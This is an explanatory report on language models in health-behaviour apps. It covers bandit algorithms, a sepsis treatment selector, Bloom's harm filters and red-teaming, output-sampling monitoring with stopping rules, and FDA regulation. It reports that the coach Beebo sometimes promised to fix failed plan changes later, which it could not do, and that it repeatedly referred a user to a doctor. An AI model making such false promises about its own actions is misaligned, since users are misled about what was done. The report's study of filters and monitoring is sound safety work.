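The proof requires a finite number of contexts, a language model that does not change, and features that capture everything about the text that affects the reward. The last condition is the hardest to guarantee. In the earlier example, praise helped, but messages with praise did worse on average because they seldom suggested a time. If the algorithm recorded only whether a message contained praise, it would learn to avoid praise and would reject instructions that asked for both praise and a suggested time, even though these would have produced the most walking.

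Brooks and colleagues found the same weakness in simulations based on data from a study of medical interns. GAMBITTS had lower regret than ordinary Thompson sampling when it used the right features or ones closely correlated with them, but it could do worse when the correlation was poor. One version learned during use what each set of instructions produces, and it did noticeably worse when there were many instructions.

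The researchers designed these simulations so that the text affected the reward. If the features of generated messages matter as little in practice as those of the VALENTINE messages did, the algorithm will have little to learn from them.

After the study, researchers can calculate the probability with which GAMBITTS chose each instruction and use these probabilities to estimate causal effects or evaluate another rule. The designers would still have to keep the probabilities away from zero. The regret bound compares the algorithm only with the best instructions on the list, judged by immediate reward, so it doesn't rule out that better instructions exist or that frequent messages wear people out.

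### The model proposes and a value estimate selects

None of these three designs estimates long-term outcomes. Pei and colleagues estimate them in R-LLMC, their system for treating sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Sepsis treatment is very different from behavioural support, but a walking programme could use the same method to choose among techniques.

Every four hours, the system chooses one of five levels of fluids and one of five levels of drugs that raise blood pressure, which gives 25 possible combinations. The researchers trained a language model to imitate clinicians' decisions. The model can answer only with these levels, so the software can calculate the exact probability the model assigns to each combination. The system then draws eight proposals from these probabilities.

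A separate numerical model, called a critic, makes two estimates of how each proposal would affect the patient's chance of surviving. The system prefers proposals on which the two estimates roughly agree and picks the one with the highest estimated value. Another language model writes an explanation after the treatment is chosen, so a persuasive explanation cannot influence the choice.

The final probabilities follow from a short formula. Rank the options from worst to best, and let F be the total probability of an option and everything below it, and G the total probability of everything below it. With N proposals, the system picks the option with probability

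F^N − G^N.

Suppose a language model in the walking programme gives loss-framing a probability of 0.6, self-monitoring 0.3 and gain-framing 0.1, and the critic ranks them in that order from worst to best. If the critic picks the highest-ranked of eight proposals, the probability of loss-framing falls to 0.6^8, or about 0.02. Self-monitoring gets 0.9^8 − 0.6^8, or about 0.41, and gain-framing gets the remaining 0.57. More proposals give the critic more influence, but with N proposals no option can become more than N times as likely as the language model made it.

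These probabilities are correct even if the critic is wrong, so they make off-policy evaluation possible again. Such evaluation is impossible with a free-text recommendation alone. As with ordinary records, researchers still have to assume sequential randomisation and estimate how likely clinicians were to choose each treatment.

#### Possible does not mean precise

The researchers evaluated the system on the records of 500 patients, scoring death as −1 and survival as +1, with a small discount for later outcomes. They estimated the system's value at 0.881, compared with 0.667 for the clinicians, a difference of 0.214 (95% confidence interval 0.091 to 0.300).

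This is much weaker evidence than the interval suggests. The system often chose differently from the clinicians, and each patient had about ten decisions, so almost nobody's treatment matched its choices throughout. After weighting, the 500 patients provided about as much information as 1.9 unweighted patients. The researchers also limited how much any one decision could change a patient's weight, and the limit affected 47% of decisions. The estimated value for a version without the agreement check was 1.02, which is higher than the best possible outcome.

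A second method, which predicts outcomes instead of weighting patients, also estimated an advantage for the system. It depends on predictions for treatments that clinicians seldom gave in similar cases. The main estimate uses the same predictions, so the two results are not independent. At another hospital, the estimated advantage was 0.058, and the confidence interval included zero.

The language model added no detectable value. When Pei and colleagues replaced it with a small neural network that proposed treatments from the same measurements, the estimated value was 0.880. They conclude that the improvement came from the selection step. A language model might contribute more where the useful information is in free text, but this system read only structured measurements.

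Unlike the hospital, a walking programme could use an app that records the probability of every choice it makes, so researchers would not have to guess how earlier decisions came about. But a programme with 450 decision points would have even fewer participants whose treatment matched a new rule from beginning to end. Researchers would still need to randomise people to such a rule to find out whether it improves activity after six months.

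## Checking and approving a system that writes its own messages

Suppose the walking app's rule uses three tailoring variables (time of day, recent steps and time since the last prompt) and divides each into four levels, giving 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 cells. An ethics committee can read every cell and its message in an afternoon. The committee may still misjudge how a message will come across, but it knows everything the app can send.

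When a language model reads what participants write and composes its own messages, a committee can read only a sample of those messages, and the sample depends on which situations the testers thought of. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, acknowledged this problem in an August 2026 discussion paper. According to DHInsights, the agency thinks methods for evaluating software with bounded inputs and fixed outputs may not suit generative devices.

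### Substitutes for reading everything

The model could write a few thousand messages in advance. Staff would read them all, delete the bad ones and let the app choose from the rest. This makes a complete check possible again, but the app can no longer respond to what someone wrote this morning. Reviewers also don't know who will get each message, so they may approve a suggestion that is fine for most people but bad for someone with a sprained ankle.

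Staff can instead read messages as the model produces them. According to the FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025), Nicholas Jacobson's team at Dartmouth did this in a trial of Therabot, a therapy chatbot, and intervened when necessary. This would be hard to do on a large scale because reading 100,000 messages a day, at 20 seconds each, would take about 70 people working eight hours each.

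Software filters are a cheaper way to check messages. *A Beginner's Guide to Applying Large Language Models in Behavioral Interventions* (Shah, Buis and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI coach for people with systemic sclerosis, a chronic autoimmune disease. The system scans what people write for signs of self-harm and constrains the coach's replies. A newer version gives the model passages from the programme's materials, which reduces factual errors, but the model can still misread a passage.

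An input filter can miss someone who only hints at a problem, and an output filter can miss an error that isn't visible in the text. When a change to someone's plan failed, Beebo, the coach in the Bloom study, sometimes said it would fix it later, which it had no way of doing. A reviewer would have to know how the app worked to spot the error.

In adversarial testing, or red-teaming, experts deliberately try to provoke bad replies. They may find failures the designers never imagined, but their tests do not measure how often these failures would happen with ordinary users.

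Test results apply only to the system the team tested, so the team should also fix the model version. Bloom, for example, used a specific dated release of GPT-4o. But situations can still arise that the tests didn't cover. If the team tested the system in spring, they may not have checked whether it would recommend a walk in a 35°C heatwave.

Finally, the app can have a simple fallback rule for when a filter blocks a message or the model fails to produce one, such as sending nothing or sending a message that staff wrote in advance. A committee can check this rule completely, but the rule helps only if something detects the problem. A cheerful template would be a terrible reply to someone who has just written about suicide, so that case needs its own fallback with crisis contacts.

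### Bloom's safety tests

Before their field study, Jörke and colleagues interviewed four experts: a doctoral candidate in clinical psychology, a project manager who had red-teamed mental health products, a former health coach, and a lab manager who had trained coaches for clinical trials. The researchers call this red-teaming, but the interviews were mostly about risky situations with real clients and how a chatbot ought to respond. The team used them to define five categories of harm:

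- bodily harm or overexertion
- body image and eating disorders
- other mental health concerns
- negative mindsets, such as exercising out of guilt
- inaccurate advice, or advice beyond the coach's competence.

For each category, a separate language model with instructions and examples checked every message Beebo drafted. If any of these filters flagged a message, a language model rewrote it before the participant saw it.

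To build and test the filters, Jörke and colleagues assembled 600 examples of a user's message and a coach's reply, half of them harmful. They wrote 100 to include in the filters' instructions. They tuned the filters with another 400 examples, most of which they had rewritten from a language model's drafts. The last 100 came from ten outside researchers, and Jörke's team later decided that seven of these were harmful replies mislabelled as safe.

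| Examples | Harmful replies that the filters flagged | Flagged replies that were harmful |
|---|---|---|
| 400 used for tuning | 98% | 89% |
| 100 from outside researchers, original labels | 96% | 78% |
| The same 100, corrected labels | 97% | 90% |

These are good results, though the mental health filter did worse, catching only 86% of the harmful replies in its category (apparently 12 of 14) with the corrected labels. The filters also flagged about 14% of the safe replies. At these rates, if 1% of a coach's messages were harmful, then out of 10,000 messages the filters would catch 97 harmful ones, miss 3 and flag almost 1,400 safe ones. There would probably be fewer false alarms in practice, because the examples included difficult cases. Even so, one participant complained that Beebo recommended a doctor whenever they mentioned not feeling well.

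After the harmful replies in the corrected test set were rewritten, the filters classified only 0.18% of them as harmful. The share of harmful messages that reach participants could be higher. The same filters judged the rewritten versions, so any harm they couldn't recognise counted as fixed. The team also rewrote every harmful reply in the test, whereas the app rewrites only those its filters flag and would send the 3% they miss unchanged.

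The benchmark can't show how often Beebo writes something harmful, because the researchers decided that half the examples would be harmful. Estimating that rate requires a random sample of real messages.

### What a sample can show

Suppose reviewers draw 600 messages at random from everything the walking app sends, and find none that are harmful. If the true share of harmful messages is p, the probability of this result is (1 − p)^600. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which that probability falls to 5%:

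(1 − p)^600 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/600) ≈ 0.005

The harmful share could therefore still be as high as 0.5%. If the app sends 100,000 messages a day, as many as 500 of them could be harmful. To bring that limit down to one a day, reviewers would have to read about 300,000 messages without finding a harmful one.

This calculation assumes that the draws are independent and that reviewers recognise every harmful message. Ten messages from one conversation provide less information than ten from different people. If reviewers recognise only half the harmful messages, the upper limit doubles to 1%.

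Harmful replies may also be concentrated in rare situations. If one message in 1,000 is a reply to someone in crisis, a random sample of 600 messages has a 55% chance of containing none of these replies. Reviewers should therefore sample crisis conversations separately, although they will need a filter to find them and will not see the ones it misses.

Monitoring means continuing to sample messages after launch, and a stopping rule specifies in advance what will make the team switch the model off. Suppose reviewers read 600 of each day's 100,000 messages, and the app returns to its fixed rule as soon as they find a harmful one. Because they read 0.6% of messages, the app will have sent about 167 harmful messages, on average, by the time they find the first. This average is the same whether harmful messages are common or rare, because when they are rare, the app sends fewer each day but reviewers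 take longer to find one. Complaints from participants could reveal the problem sooner, but people who dislike a message may just stop using the app.

Some harms do not appear in any single message. Thirty suggestions in a row to take it easy could talk someone out of exercising, even though each may be sensible on its own. To detect this, reviewers have to follow people over time, which gives them much smaller samples than checking single messages does. The four-week field study of Beebo had 26 users. Even if none of them was harmed, the 95% upper limit on the rate of harm would be 11%.

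### Attachment, over-reliance and private matters

People who hear from a friendly coach every day may become attached to it or rely on it too much. Jörke and colleagues warn about both risks but measured neither. Participants with Beebo rated their interactions as more human-like than participants without it did (3.5 compared with 2.8). One participant, who was recovering from a car accident, compared Beebo's encouragement to a physical therapist's. Average daily time in the app with Beebo fell from about seven minutes on the first day to two and a half on the last. This doesn't suggest growing dependence, though a few people could still have used it heavily.

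Evidence from clinical practice is more worrying, but it is anecdotal. At the FDA's advisory meeting in November 2025, the military psychiatrist Anthony Becker described patients whose relationships with AI tools had undermined their intention to spend more time with other people. A chatbot with this effect would defeat the purpose of a programme that encourages lonely people to contact friends and family.

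The FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025) lists unhealthy relationships with chatbots among the risks and recommends warnings about overuse and a clear statement that the system is not a human therapist. Tom Maddox, a committee member, doubted that reminders would be enough and suggested regulators might have to limit what such systems may do. Jacobson replied that some bond is part of therapy, and that a well-designed system should direct that bond towards treatment instead of companionship.

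Over-reliance might become visible when the support ends. A trial could withdraw the coach after six months and check whether walking falls more than it does among people who lose template messages. The four-week Bloom study couldn't test this because the coach ran throughout.

When an app asks users why they stayed at home, some will mention a miscarriage, a violent partner or heavy drinking, which a step counter would never record. Bloom encrypted its stored chats, but it used OpenAI's model over the internet, so another company's computers processed the text. Safety checks can also reduce privacy. Therabot's team stored messages on servers that met US health privacy rules and did not train the model on the messages, but staff read every one. Users who know this may not mention the problems that safety checks are meant to detect.

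### Wellness products and medical devices

In the United States, the checks the law requires depend largely on what a company says its product is for. Software is not legally a medical device if its purpose is to encourage a healthy lifestyle and it is unrelated to diagnosing, preventing or treating a disease. The FDA's *General Wellness* (2026), guidance revised in January, adds that the agency does not intend to examine low-risk wellness products to see whether they are devices. A company may say that such a product encourages exercise, which, as part of a healthy lifestyle, can help people avoid high blood pressure. The product would no longer qualify if the company claimed that it treats obesity or an anxiety disorder.

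The walking app would therefore probably count as a wellness product even if a language model wrote every message. The guidance's examples of products too risky for the category include sunlamps, implants and lasers, and none of the examples involves generated text. The FDA also points out that being in the category does not show that a product is safe or effective.

For products that estimate values such as blood pressure from a sensor, the guidance excludes treatment advice. A team can check a fixed list of messages against this condition before launch, but a chatbot connected to a smartwatch might break it, without anyone intending it, the first time someone asks what to do about a high reading.

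### What the FDA's advisers recommended

If a company says its chatbot treats depression, the chatbot is a medical device and normally needs authorisation before the company can sell it. On 6 November 2025, the FDA asked its advisory committee about a hypothetical therapy chatbot that doctors would prescribe to adults with major depression who were not in therapy.

The committee thought the chatbot could improve access to care, but wanted trials with a stronger comparison than a waiting list. It also wanted to know how often the chatbot missed signs of danger and whether people functioned better in daily life, as well as their scores on a symptom questionnaire. Members considered sale without a prescription much riskier, especially if the chatbot also made the diagnosis. For people aged 21 or younger, they asked for large, separate trials with specialists in child mental health.

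FDA staff also presented the agency's approach to planned changes. In a predetermined change control plan, a manufacturer describes future updates and how it will test them. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those updates without a new application. Such a plan might allow a switch to a newer language model that passes specified tests, but it could hardly cover an unannounced change by the model's provider.

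Speakers disagreed about who should check for deterioration. Jacobson thought developers should test their own systems and the FDA should audit the process. Michael Abrams of the consumer group Public Citizen wanted the analysis done before authorisation. Diana Zuckerman, who heads the health research group NCHR, thought it was nearly impossible for the FDA to evaluate constantly changing systems with its resources. Keeping the same model version would remove part of this problem, at least until the provider withdrew that version.

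### Developments in 2026

The FDA has since launched a pilot that lets some companies offer devices before authorisation. The *TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot* covers clinician-supervised care under a Medicare payment programme for conditions that include high blood pressure, obesity, depression and anxiety. The agency plans to choose up to about ten manufacturers in each of four clinical areas and expects them to apply for authorisation later, using data from the pilot.

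One participant is Limbic, whose voice agent delivers 20-minute cognitive behavioural therapy sessions by phone with clinician oversight, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Limbic selected to FDA pilot, will test voice AI therapy*. The pilot could provide far more conversations than a premarket test, but the FDA does not list a control group among the information it may request from companies. The data may therefore show how often problems occur but not whether the therapy works.

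The August discussion paper suggests assessing generative devices somewhat like doctors, through exams, supervision and public reporting. The trade publication MedTech Dive reports that the FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale in return for more monitoring afterwards. But an exam tests only a sample of a device's behaviour. Becker told the 2025 meeting that language models had outperformed physicians on licensing exams but could not recognise when a question was impossible to answer.

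None of this is policy yet. The FDA explains on the accompanying web page, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance. Reuter (2026) reports in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* that the comment period closed on 19 October after hundreds of submissions. By September, the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with some form of AI, but none with generative AI.

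### Would strict review keep out useful support?

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce warns in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) that badly designed rules could delay patients' access to useful tools and discourage investment. At the 2025 meeting, Thomas Hull of Slingshot AI, which makes a wellness chatbot called Ash, argued that people were already turning to generative AI because they couldn't get other help. MedTech Dive cites a study in which nearly a quarter of language-model users reported using the models for their mental health. Keeping a purpose-built product off the market may leave these people with a general chatbot that nobody has tested as therapy.

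Strict rules for medical devices can also backfire. A company can avoid them by dropping its medical claims and selling much the same chatbot as a wellness product, without having to run a trial.

Critics reply that a wellness label does not keep vulnerable people away. Zuckerman pointed out that users can move quickly from mild problems to a crisis. Abrams feared that companies would use FDA authorisation to defend themselves against compensation claims from people they had harmed. The popularity of untested chatbots is a good reason to use one as the comparison in a trial, but it doesn't show that a new product is any better.

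The randomised trial of the Therabot chatbot is probably the best argument for approving systems that write their own messages faster, since it found strong improvements in depression, anxiety and eating-disorder symptoms. But staff monitored every message, so the trial doesn't show how safe the chatbot would be without that monitoring.

The FDA would probably not require a review of the walking app, so the team and its ethics committee would have to decide how strict to be. On present evidence, users would lose little if the team were cautious, because people using the app with Beebo were not measurably more active than people using it without Beebo. The team could start by sending everyone messages that staff had already read, and let the model write freely for a few hundred people whose conversations staff could follow. It could then expand that group as staff checked more messages.
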